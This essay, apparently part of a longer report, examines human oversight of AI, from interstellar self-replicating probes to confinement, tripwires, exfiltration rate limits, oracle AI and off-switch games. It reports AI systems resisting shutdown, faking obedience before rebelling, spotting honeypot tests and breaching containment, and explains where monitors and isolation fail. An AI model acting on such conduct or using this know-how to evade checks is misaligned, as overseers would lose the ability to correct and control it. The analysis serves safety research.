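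They consider their assumptions about rockets and dust the weakest. A probe has to carry the fuel it uses to slow down, and the amount rises exponentially as the engine gets less efficient. They assume that a fission rocket achieves 90% of the theoretical efficiency, which gives a starting mass of about 31 tonnes for a 30-gram payload. At 50%, their formula gives about 3,500 tonnes.

At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust could destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is $e^{dA\rho}$, where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the probe's cross-section and $\rho$ the density of dangerous specks. For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31, which the paper rounds up to 40. With ten times as much dust, about 700 trillion would be needed.

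Even 11,400 years is brief compared with the age of the universe, so none of this matters much to the original question. It matters more for AI that works for people, because 11,400 years is longer than recorded history.

Ellery estimates that self-copying probes could fill the Galaxy in about a million years, and concludes from their apparent absence that there are no other technological civilisations. Their absence could instead mean that one of the steps in spreading through space is much harder than it seems in theory.

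### What exists in late 2026

Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself from raw material, in space or on Earth, though people have demonstrated separate steps on a small scale.

In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars, of about 210 and 246 metres, along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned from images of the terrain. Engineers checked the commands in a simulation before sending them, and the rover also has its own, simpler software for steering around obstacles. Claude was running on Earth, so the drives show that AI can take over some of the work of mission control, but not that it can run a distant site alone.

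The same rover carried MOXIE, a device that made oxygen from the Martian atmosphere. It produced 122 grams in 16 runs between 2021 and 2023. An astronaut breathes about 840 grams a day.

Tests of building with soil have mostly used imitation lunar soil made on Earth. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, says it has made solar cells and wire from it. China sent bricks of imitation lunar soil to its space station in 2024 to see how they withstand conditions outside the station, and brought some back a year later. These tests cover refining and making parts, but people did much of the work that a settlement would have to automate.

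Computing in orbit has also started on a small scale. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100, a chip common in data centres, and used it to train a very small language model. That chip draws up to 700 watts, while the computer in Hein and Baxter's probe would need over 100,000 times as much power.

The announced plans are far larger. Google plans to launch two prototype satellites with AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The following month its head, Elon Musk, said the company had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" on the Moon, which he thought possible in less than ten years. He said work on a Mars city would begin in five to seven years. China intends to try making bricks from real lunar soil with its Chang'e-8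 mission towards the end of the decade.

Such dates often slip. In 2017 SpaceX aimed to land its first cargo ships on Mars in 2022, but it had not landed any by October 2026.

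## Human oversight of AI at interplanetary and interstellar distance

The settlement scenarios assume that people stay in charge of machines they may never visit. At such distances, all oversight depends on messages. Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so no engineering can reduce the delay below the time light takes to make the trip.

| Place | Signal there and back | Growth in that time if machines double yearly | Closest practical oversight |
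|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | Too small to matter | Direct steering |
| Mars | About 6 to 45 minutes | Less than 0.01% | Approval of plans |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun | 8.5 years | About 360-fold | Rules fixed before departure |

### From steering to standing orders

In the early 1970s, Soviet operators on Earth drove two rovers on the Moon. A person on Earth watching a lunar factory could stop a machine within seconds of seeing a mistake.

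On Mars, a rover could drive off a cliff before anyone on Earth saw the edge, so engineers send a plan and leave the details to the machine. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Space and AI*, the Perseverance rover classifies terrain and charts routes with minimal help from the ground. People can still reject a plan or order a shutdown. A 45-minute wait for their answer hardly matters for a factory that takes a year to copy itself, but an AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, like Agent-4 in AI 2027, would have the equivalent of a day and a half to think in that time. Roughly every two years, the Sun also disrupts the signals, and NASA stops sending commands to Mars for about two weeks.

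News of a problem at Proxima Centauri would take more than four years to reach Earth, and a correction would take as long to get back. Machines that double every year would by then have multiplied by $2^{8.5}\approx360$. The former American diplomat Michael Michaud points out that people would have to wait years more to learn whether a probe had obeyed. If it hadn't, there would be nearly 7,000 times as many machines as at the start by the time they found out. Slower copying would be much less alarming, since machines that double every five years would only triple before the correction arrived. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, also expect replicators to eventually wear out or move to other work.

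Empires had a mild version of this problem. In 1775 the politician Edmund Burke warned the British Parliament about governing America from London: "Seas roll, and months pass, between the order and the execution." The colonies declared independence the next year, though distance was only one of the reasons.

The delay also affects a wider dispute about whether people can control advanced AI. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the reasoning of LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in podcast interviews. Yampolskiy holds that permanent control would require extremely complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more. LeCun expects developers to manage the risks by improving systems gradually and adding countermeasures as problems appear. Even if LeCun's method works on Earth, it needs quick feedback, which a probe at another star can't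 provide.

People could travel with the machines and oversee them. That would remove the delay, but the settlers would be in charge rather than the makers on Earth. On a Founder mission, the AI would have raised the settlers who oversee it. A second AI could inspect the first locally, but nobody on Earth could promptly correct the second AI either.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to give "continuing supervision" to private activities in space, which is hard to do when an exchange of messages takes 8.5 years. Engelsberg Ideas notes that existing space law also leaves it unclear who is liable for an autonomous system's actions.

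### Faults that copies inherit

Rules fixed before departure help only if the machines keep them. Suppose each machine makes two copies and then wears out, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of acquiring a fault in its goals that all its descendants inherit. After 30 generations, the share of lineages that are still sound and the number of machines that are not would be

$$0.999^{30}\approx97\%,\qquad (1-0.999^{30})\times2^{30}\approx32\text{ million}.$$

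Even a 97% success rate leaves 32 million faulty machines out of about a billion, and people might have to worry about any one of them.

The 0.1% figure is only illustrative, and most damage would be less dangerous. Michaud suggests that radiation during the voyage could alter a probe's AI, but random damage usually breaks a machine, which then can't copy itself. Kowald (2015), in *Why Is There No Von Neumann Probe On Ceres?*, proposes that runaway copying errors explain why no alien probes have turned up in our solar system. The dangerous faults are those that leave a machine working well but for the wrong purpose.

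A fault that makes machines copy themselves faster would be worse still. Suppose each affected machine makes three copies instead of two. There is an 87% chance that at least one such fault appears by the tenth generation, when the machines have made about 2,000 copies. Twenty generations later, if materials last, the descendants of a single faulty machine would number $3^{20}$, or about 3.5 billion, more than three times as many as all the machines without the fault. Natural selection would favour machines that ignore limits on copying, even if no AI planned a revolt.

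### Safeguards and their costs

Spacecraft already use error-correcting codes, which add redundant data that lets a computer detect and repair damage. The simplest code stores several copies of a message and takes a majority vote. Suppose each copy of a machine's goals independently has a 0.1% chance of a fault. A vote among three copies fails only when at least two are faulty, which happens about three times in a million. That would cut the 32 million faulty machines to about 97,000. Five copies would cut them to about 320, and seven to about one.

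In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben make the same point more generally. The resources that such codes need grow steadily while the error rate falls exponentially, so the extra memory required is manageable. For a population of about a million machines, they suggest aiming for one error in $10^{15}$ bits. The description of NASA's seed factory contains 272 billion bits, so at that rate about one copy in 3,700 would contain a wrong bit. Among a billion machines after 30 generations, nearly 9 million would. Most of those errors would probably be harmless, but an error rate that suits a lunar industry is too high for one spreading between stars.

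Codes protect only stored data. If an AI's goals sat in a separate file, the machine could keep checking it against a clean copy. But in current models, whatever works like a goal is spread through the same weights as everything else, so further training can change it. Ellery and Eiben would therefore freeze the machines' neural networks before deployment and allow no learning afterwards. They would also let the machines receive messages but not send any to one another, so that the machines couldn't pool their computing power.

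Both measures make the machines less useful. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge a dilemma even on the Moon, because 3D-printed circuits vary slightly and need some adjustment after manufacture. An AI that had to keep a new ecosystem alive would need to learn far more than that. Machines that can't send messages also can't warn one another about a faulty neighbour. No code would help if the designers got the goals wrong at the start, because it would preserve the mistake.

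A cap on generations limits how many machines can go wrong. In the example where each machine makes two copies, if copying stopped after ten generations, the last generation would have 1,024 machines, about ten of them faulty. *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022) models a cap on telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten as cells divide. Each machine would carry a strip of blank memory cells and physically remove one before every round of copying. When none were left, copying would stop.

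Capping the number of copying rounds also limits growth. In Ellery's version, the parents survive and make two more copies each round, so the population triples, reaching about 1.6 million after 13 rounds. He thinks settling the Galaxy would take 24 rounds and 424 billion machines, although his own formula gives 282 billion. A cap that high gives little protection. Making two copies per round also requires a second counter, and if that one fails, copying may never stop, which Ellery compares to cancer. As a last resort, he would store a computer virus in every machine to wreck its neural network if it began a third copy. But the machines would have to copy the virus too, and it could also pick up faults.

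The third safeguard is to require machines to get permission before they copy themselves. Ellery and Eiben would enforce this on the Moon by withholding materials. Sodium and chlorine would come from Earth, and a depot at the lunar south pole would control metals such as tungsten and nickel. Even a machine that ignores orders because its goals are faulty can't make motors without these materials. However, the depots would become congested as the machine population grows. Building all the machines in one central factory would give people tighter control, but the population would no longer grow exponentially.

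Distance badly weakens human control over self-replicating machines. Ellery and Eiben note that withholding salt from them wouldn't work on Mars, which has its own. At Proxima Centauri, if a machine needed a year to copy itself and 8.5 years to get permission from Earth, the population would double every 9.5 years. In 30 years it would grow about eightfold, compared with a billionfold without the wait. Approving several generations in advance would save time but remove the checks in between. Of the safeguards in his earlier work with Eiben, Ellery thinks only error-correcting codes would suit an interstellar probe.

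Michaud advises designers not to give such machines the ability to reproduce at all. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in the 1980s that wise civilisations would reach the same conclusion, because self-replicating probes would threaten their own builders. Ellery doubts that people would give up self-replication, because it is so useful.

### Whether governance has to come first

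People often recommend settling space so that a single disaster, such as an asteroid impact, can't kill everyone. Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that settling beyond the solar system becomes dangerous because some disasters could spread from star to star. The least speculative example is a self-replicating weapon that seeks out inhabited worlds. Each independent settlement is another place where someone could release one, and a single release would be enough to start such a disaster.

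Suppose a settled star system has a one-in-a-billion chance each year of starting such a disaster. A single system would probably be safe for hundreds of millions of years. With 100 million independent systems, the chance that at least one of them starts one is about 10% a year and over 99% within 50 years. Stone concludes that over a long enough time catastrophe is almost certain unless governance travels ahead of the settlers or with them.

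The governance Stone describes would have to be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would need to know every way to cause the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent, watch all relevant activity, have the power to stop anyone, and deal with any aliens it met. Stone remarks that some of these requirements basically describe God, and that meeting them might take a superintelligence. Oversight would then be reversed, with an AI supervising people across the Galaxy and nobody able to supervise it. Stone concedes that the idea sounds authoritarian and hopes that a long period of reflection before departure might produce something better.

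The calculation relies on an annual risk that never falls. If the total risk were 1% in the first century and halved in each later one, the cumulative risk would never exceed 2%. But for that to happen, the risk from each system would have to fall faster than the number of systems grew, and Stone would reasonably ask what could cause that.

One reader replied that people will almost certainly have built a superintelligence before they settle other stars, and that it will govern the settlements from the start. Stone answered that the first mission matters more than the first civilisation, because it may set off a spread that nobody can stop, and it could leave before any superintelligence exists. Later ships might still overtake it. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take over 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri, and one that left 30 years later at half the speed of light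 would arrive about four years before it. The first settlers would then arrive to find a government already in place, and they might not welcome it.

A more serious objection is that star systems may be easy to defend, in which case a weapon released in one wouldn't destroy the rest. Stone expects attackers to win in the end but admits to being in a minority. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if defence is easy, whoever first received a star system could in principle keep it for ever, so the initial division would shape everything afterwards. Strong defences would therefore make Stone's catastrophe less likely but make it more important to agree on rules before anyone leaves.

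An agreement not to expand into space may be impossible to enforce. In *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson imagines a ban that lasts 1,000 years and then lapses just long enough for someone to launch one self-replicating probe. The outcome for the universe is the same as if there had been no ban. To make the ban last, its supporters would have to send their own probes to occupy other worlds and keep everyone else away. Olson thinks small, secretive groups with absolute faith in their cause are the most likely to launch first, because large organisations would struggle to agree on a purpose and would be easy for rivals to infiltrate.

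Launching first would not guarantee success, because a faster probe launched later could overtake the first. Over the distance to the nearest large galaxy, a probe at 51% of the speed of light would arrive about 100,000 years before one at 50%. Each group would therefore have a reason to prevent later launches by others, perhaps by violence on Earth.

Olson is less worried about AI itself. He accepts that controlling a superintelligence is a serious challenge, but thinks an instruction to stay within a small region of space is much harder to get wrong than an instruction to make everyone happy. This seems right about writing the instruction, but making an AI and all its copies obey it is a separate problem.

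### A rogue AI and its distant copies

An AI that had escaped human control would also have to govern at a distance. *Rogue ASI Can't Stay Aligned to Itself* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that such an AI couldn't safely send capable agents to other stars, because any of them might seize power for itself. Weak agents would be safer but could do less, and putting strong agents in charge of them would give each supervisor an army it could use to rebel. Rebels could also pretend to obey and then strike before news of the revolt reached the centre. A cautious AI might therefore stay on one planet, which could explain why astronomers see no sign of alien machines.

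A reader objected that an accurate copy would have the same goals as the original and so no reason to rebel. The AI could also send simple probes, vet its agents thoroughly and have them watch one another. If one rebelled anyway, it would control only one star system, surrounded by loyal neighbours. The essayist replied that copies in different places would gradually diverge. One might decide it knew a better way to serve the shared goal and persuade others. The centre would have to stop every rebellion, because a single success would be enough for the rebels.

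Whether an AI's copies would come into conflict depends largely on what the AI wants. Bostrom's hypothetical AI that calculates pi doesn't care which machine finds the next digit, so two accurate copies would have little to fight about except methods. If each copy instead wants to rule, making a copy creates a rival. A superintelligence could probably inspect its copies better than people can inspect an AI, and it could use the same codes and caps. But it would face the same signal delays, and each additional copy would add to the chances of something going wrong.

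The argument gives some reason to doubt that a rogue AI would fill the Galaxy, but it does little to reassure people on Earth, because an AI that refused to travel would stay there.

### AI as humanity's successor

Some people think it would be a mistake to keep control over AI that leaves Earth. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it. On this view, bodies that need air, food and protection from radiation are poorly suited to spreading life or intelligence through space. The things that deserve to survive are knowledge, curiosity and perhaps culture, which machines could carry much further.

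Human settlers would be hard to oversee too. One reader of Michaud's essay said that a colony is a kind of self-reproducing machine, which could found more colonies and turn hostile over time. Another asked why people should trust their biological descendants more than the machines they build. No generation has controlled what its great-grandchildren valued, and most people don't consider this a catastrophe. If the machines had experiences, keeping them obedient forever might also be wrong.

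The comparison with children has limits. Human descendants inherit much the same capacity for pain, affection and boredom, so people can guess fairly well what their lives will be like. Nobody knows whether an AI would experience anything. According to Stone, one way a galactic civilisation could lose its value is if machines that feel nothing replaced sentient beings. Advocates could reply that they would launch only machines they had good reason to think were conscious and decent. But they would then need a reliable test for both qualities and a way to preserve them through thousands of copies.

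In a milder scenario that avoids part of this conflict, AI could go to the stars while people stayed on Earth or followed later. According to Engelsberg Ideas, long missions are likely to depend on hybrids of human and machine rather than on machines that replace people entirely. Neither arrangement requires anyone to die or give up power on Earth. But the machines would still pose a risk to the people who stayed behind, because any machine able to reach another star could also return.

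## Disconnection and limits on storage, memory and computing power

An AI in a data centre on Earth is easier to restrain than one at another star, because people decide before they start it what it can reach, what it can learn and how much hardware it gets. Bostrom called such measures capability control in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). They don't depend on the AI having good goals, so they appeal to people who doubt that developers can reliably give it such goals. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom thought people would have to set them up before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be too powerful to limit.

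### Confinement, restriction and alarms

Confinement, which Bostrom calls boxing, restricts the channels between an AI and the world. People might run the AI on a computer with no network connection and let it communicate only through a screen. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) mentions the extreme case of a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. An AI that nobody could communicate with would be harmless but also useless.

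Every channel that makes the AI useful also lets it affect people, so confinement always involves a compromise between usefulness and safety. It works only if the builders know about every channel and the people who talk to the AI don't do harm on its behalf. Builders often overlook channels, as testers did before several of the 2026 breaches. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of the American congressman Ted Lieu, describes a similar case at Meta.

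People can also limit what an AI can do or know, which Bostrom calls stunting. They might run it on slow hardware or keep certain subjects out of its training data. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to his chapter, notes that it may be hard to make an AI both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be useful, and that a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little information. One reader proposed keeping an AI ignorant of computers, chip design and programming. Another doubted this was possible, because understanding such structures is probably part of general intelligence.

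Narrower gaps in knowledge seem easier to create. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and AISI filtered out text on dangerous biology from the training data of some small language models. The models did much worse on that subject and about as well as before on others, though they could still use the missing information if someone supplied it. This method requires developers to know in advance which knowledge is dangerous. That is feasible for pathogens but much harder for persuasion or planning, skills an AI needs for ordinary work.

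Alarms, or tripwires, leave an AI more freedom but stop it if they detect a warning sign, such as forbidden behaviour, unexpected ability or suspicious content in its reasoning. Developers can also test whether an AI will misbehave by setting up a tempting opportunity, called a "honeypot". This works only if the AI can't recognise the honeypot, which is hard to ensure. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to judge whether the company's blackmail scenario was real, the model usually wrote that it was a test.

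OpenAI built a large alarm system after the Hugging Face breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored.

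Much of the effort goes into dealing with false alarms. Suppose a company has a million runs a day, of which ten are dangerous, and its alarm catches all ten but also goes off in 0.1% of the harmless ones. Staff then have about 1,010 alerts to check, 99% of them false. At half an hour each, these would take 63 people a full working day. Making the alarm less sensitive would save work but miss some of the ten, so it makes sense for automated investigators to check the alerts first. But those investigators are AI systems too and can make mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it reviewed.

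An alarm is also of little use if people restart the system unchanged. They have to find out what went wrong, and competitors may not wait while they do.

### An AI that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined the oracle AI, a confined system that only answers questions. It has no robots, bank account or access to other computers, so people have to carry out anything it recommends. The researchers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

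The danger comes from the oracle's answers, because if people do whatever it advises, it has as much influence as they do. Keeping the answers short helps a good deal. If engineers ask the oracle to choose between two bridge designs that they have already checked and would accept, the worst it can do is pick the poorer one. Ten yes-or-no answers select one of $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possibilities, which a team might still be able to check in advance. There are too many possible pages of text to list, so people have to judge a page-long answer after reading it. Unfortunately, the most valuable answers, such as the design of a new drug, are long.

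Even an honest oracle can cause trouble if its designers reward it only for accuracy. Suppose a government asks whether a bank will fail and publishes the answer. If the oracle answers yes, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it answers no, they stay calm and the bank survives. Either answer would turn out to be accurate, so the reward gives the oracle no reason to prefer the one that saves the bank.

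An oracle with long-term goals could also have the usual instrumental reasons to leave its box, as well as a reason specific to oracles, which is that controlling the questions would let it choose easy ones. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and comparing their answers. This should catch errors that only one of them makes, but oracles trained on similar data may share a fault.

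### What the halting problem rules out

A more ambitious safeguard would be a program that determines whether any AI will do harm before it runs. Alfonseca and colleagues proved in a 2021 journal paper that no program can do this correctly in every case.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this for all programs and inputs. If there were a program that could, someone could write a second program that runs this checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about it.

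Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can tell, for any program and any input, whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$ and input $I$. Write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program reaches its harmful part only if $T$ stops. It therefore does harm if $T$ stops, and does none if $T$ runs for ever.
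4. By asking Harm about the new program, one would learn whether $T$ stops. This would work for every $T$ and $I$, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it shows much less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it doesn't show that any particular AI is impossible to check. Many programs are easy to prove harmless, such as one that adds two numbers and stops. A cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove safe. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one.

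Alfonseca and colleagues exclude that solution by definition. They call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act when there is not. An AI in a sealed room is therefore not "contained" in their sense, because the room also blocks its harmless actions. Most people would call it contained, though far less useful. The proof also assumes that the program can take some harmful action. If confinement removes every such action, the new program in step 2 can't do any harm and the argument fails.

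Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether every program will stop applies to machines with unlimited memory. A machine with $n$ bits of memory and no new input can be in at most $2^n$ different states, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. In principle, one could find out whether it stops by watching it for long enough. This is no practical help, since even 300 bits allow about $2\times10^{90}$ states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A time limit is more useful. If people cut a program off after an hour, it always stops, and the remaining question is what it could do in that hour. That may still be very hard to answer, but Turing's proof does not rule out an answer.

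The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues use to illustrate the difficulty, is unsolvable in general but can be solved in particular cases. A "busy beaver" is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No program can identify the busy beaver for every size. When they wrote in 2016, the best known machine with five states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run for ever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved that the best known machine was the busy beaver for its size. The proof came 35 years after the machine was discovered, which suggests that checking an AI with a trillion weights could be very hard.

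Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They object that a superintelligence would be useful for problems like epidemics and climate change, which require it to take in the state of the world and run any kind of program. Their argument is that restrictions would make a superintelligence less useful, which is convincing for an AI that has to act freely but less so for one that proposes a vaccine for people to test in a laboratory. They also point out that people use phones every day without any proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that similar practical confidence in a superintelligence would be justified, but their theorem doesn't show whether it would be.

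### Memory, disk space and computing power

"Storage limits" can refer to several restrictions, which prevent different things.

A limit on memory between sessions stops an AI from building on its earlier work. In most current systems, the weights stay fixed during use, and the AI remembers earlier sessions only through saved files that someone feeds back to it. If the developers delete those files, the AI starts afresh. This makes long secret plans harder, but an agent working on a month-long project would have to relearn the project each session. People can still keep full records, provided the AI can't read them.

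Deleting the file where an AI keeps its notes works only if it can't leave notes elsewhere. In the tests of 2026, agents shared information through a message board and through material left in public places, either of which can serve as memory. Forgetting also doesn't change an AI's dispositions. If a model tends to conclude from its instructions that it should resist shutdown, it may reach the same conclusion in every session without remembering the previous one.

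A limit on disk space can prevent a model from storing a complete copy of itself. If its weights fill a terabyte, for example, they won't fit on a machine with 100 gigabytes of spare disk. Such a limit rarely interferes with office work, although scientific data often needs more space. But the model could still save small files, such as a harmful program or a message to an accomplice.

A cap on computing power limits how fast an AI can think, how many copies can run at once and whether it can train a successor. It also makes stolen weights less useful. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory would take at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Such a cap is costly because speed and the number of copies are much of what customers pay for.

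A cap on computing power also weakens over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If that continued, after four years the same cap would allow performance that had previously taken $2^{6}=64$ times as much computing power. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to hold performance constant, and each reduction would affect more ordinary users.

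### How long a model takes to leave

Limits on outgoing data make use of the fact that large models are bulky. Suppose a model has one trillion weights and each takes up one byte. The whole model is then a terabyte, and if only one megabyte may leave the building each second, sending it takes

$$\frac{10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{10^{6}\text{ bytes per second}}=10^{6}\text{ seconds}\approx11.6\text{ days}.$$

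Halving the model's size halves the time. The rate matters even more because designers can choose it over a huge range.

| Permitted rate | Time to send one terabyte | Share sent in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours | 36% |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days | 0.36% |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 0.0036% |

The last column matters because a slow transfer gives people time to notice. If it takes an hour for an alarm to sound and staff to stop the transfer, more than a third of the model would get out at the highest rate in the table, but only a small and probably useless fragment at the middle rate. At 10 kilobytes a second, the model would probably be obsolete before the transfer finished. Without an alarm, though, the whole model would be stolen in a week and a half even at the middle rate.

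A company can't apply such a limit to everything it sends out, because the answers it sends to customers are outgoing data too. If a million people each receive 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, that is 400 megabytes a second, or a terabyte every 42 minutes. The company therefore has to separate ordinary answers from everything else that leaves the machines holding the weights.

Anthropic introduced limits of this kind for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). They restrict the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold the weights, and security systems can block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and expected eventually to make the limits low enough that stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into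 its systems. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the permitted rate, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above for Claude.

Anthropic designed these protections mainly against human thieves, but a limit on outgoing data works the same way whoever is sending it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) notes that security for weights also guards against a model that tries to copy itself out. Google recommends measures against data theft once its models have substantially sped up AI development, and further isolation of the weights once the models could fully automate the work of its AI researchers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists encrypted weights, limits on how fast staff can query unreleased models, and isolated environments for running models, with outgoing connections restricted by default.

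These are the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face a few weeks after the company published its list. Limits on outgoing data would have done little to prevent that breach, because it didn't require moving any model weights. In August OpenAI added stronger isolation for programs that models write, and network controls intended to prevent a single broken barrier from opening a way to the internet.

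### Why isolation is hard to keep

An isolated AI agent can't do most of the work companies buy agents for. If a task takes a person ten hours and an AI with direct access to the company's systems six minutes, the AI is 100 times as fast. But if someone has to spend an hour checking the result and transferring it by hand, the task takes 1.1 hours, and the AI is only about nine times as fast. A faster AI would barely help, because the person's hour is nearly all of the total. A competitor that skips that hour of work finishes each task in one-eleventh of the time.

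The history of chatbots fits this reasoning. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it was close to an oracle because it could only reply with text. Within four months, OpenAI announced tools that let it browse the web and run code.

Developers will accept some of the expense and delay of isolating their models, at least after a public failure. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. The company wrote that the new requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and many runs of its Astra model were still on hold in mid-August. Banks and weapons laboratories also keep some systems isolated for decades because a breach would do them more harm than the inconvenience of isolation. Isolation is likely to last longest where the company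 that would save money by ending it would also have to pay for the damage from a breach.

One careful developer can't protect everyone by confining its own AI. Google writes that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it judges that the benefits of the highest levels probably don't justify the harm to innovation. OpenAI observed in April 2026 that advanced abilities tend to spread quickly beyond a few leading companies. If a cautious company confines its AI, somebody else's unconfined AI may overtake it, so *Superintelligence 13* compares capability control to slowing down research, which helps mainly by giving people more time. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a confined AI could itself help people reach a safer situation.

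Publishing a model's weights removes most of these limits at once. Restricting how fast the weights can leave becomes pointless, and whoever downloads a copy decides how much memory, hardware and internet access it gets. DeepSeek's R1, which the Chinese company published in January 2025, has 671 billion weights of about one byte each, so anyone with a connection of 100 megabytes a second can download it in less than two hours. Google warns that releasing weights may also let people remove the safeguards trained into a model, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

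Some restrictions still hold after a model is published. People need expensive chips to run a large model, and a model that never learned a dangerous subject still lacks that knowledge after it is downloaded. In the experiment on dangerous biology, the filtered models still knew comparatively little about the subject after considerable retraining on the missing material. But a determined user with enough data and hardware could presumably teach a model what its makers had left out.

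## Whether an AI would let itself be switched off

Isolation and storage limits restrain an AI whether or not it accepts them. Designers could also try to build an AI that has no reason to resist being switched off. Researchers treat this as a problem of incentives and study it mostly with mathematical models, so each result applies to a real AI only as far as it resembles the agent in the model.

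### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has a plan and a person who can switch the robot off. The robot can carry out the plan at once without asking her, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure whether the plan would make her better off.

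Suppose the plan is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. If she always judges correctly, the robot's options are worth

$$\text{act: } 0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2,\qquad \text{switch off: } 0,\qquad \text{wait: } 0.6\times10+0.4\times0=6.$$

Waiting for the human's decision is best for the robot because she stops the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. The robot gains because it learns from her decision whether the plan is good. Lightning could also switch the robot off, but the robot has no reason to risk being struck, because whether lightning strikes doesn't depend on whether the plan is good.

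People are not perfect judges. Suppose the robot is now 90% sure that the plan is good, and the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. Acting is worth $0.9\times10-0.1\times20=7$, while waiting is worth

$$0.9\times10\times(1-e)-0.1\times20\times e=9-11e.$$

So the robot waits only if she errs less than about 18% of the time ($2/11$). If it were 99% sure, the limit would be about 2%. In the first example, where it was much less sure, the limit is about 43%, and above that the robot would switch itself off rather than act. If people sometimes choose badly, then, a robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the robot has to use what people tell it to estimate what they want.

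Sometimes the robot would be right to overrule a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't let the child switch it off. But a superintelligence might see adults as similarly unfit to make that decision. As an AI becomes more capable, it may have good reason to be surer of its plans, while people find those plans harder to judge, and both changes give it less reason to let them decide.

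Designers could make an AI less sure than the evidence warrants, but it would then be worse at choosing plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this extra uncertainty reduces the AI's performance more when it has more plans to choose from.

An AI sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, in which the AI and the person know different things. Suppose a broken gauge makes a safe plan look dangerous, and the AI knows this but can't tell the person. She would sensibly stop the plan, so the AI serves her better by not asking. Oddly, letting the two exchange a little information can make the AI defer less.

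### When the design itself is wrong

The robot in the game already wants what is best for people, whereas people mostly need an off switch for an AI whose design has gone wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) presses this objection. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.)

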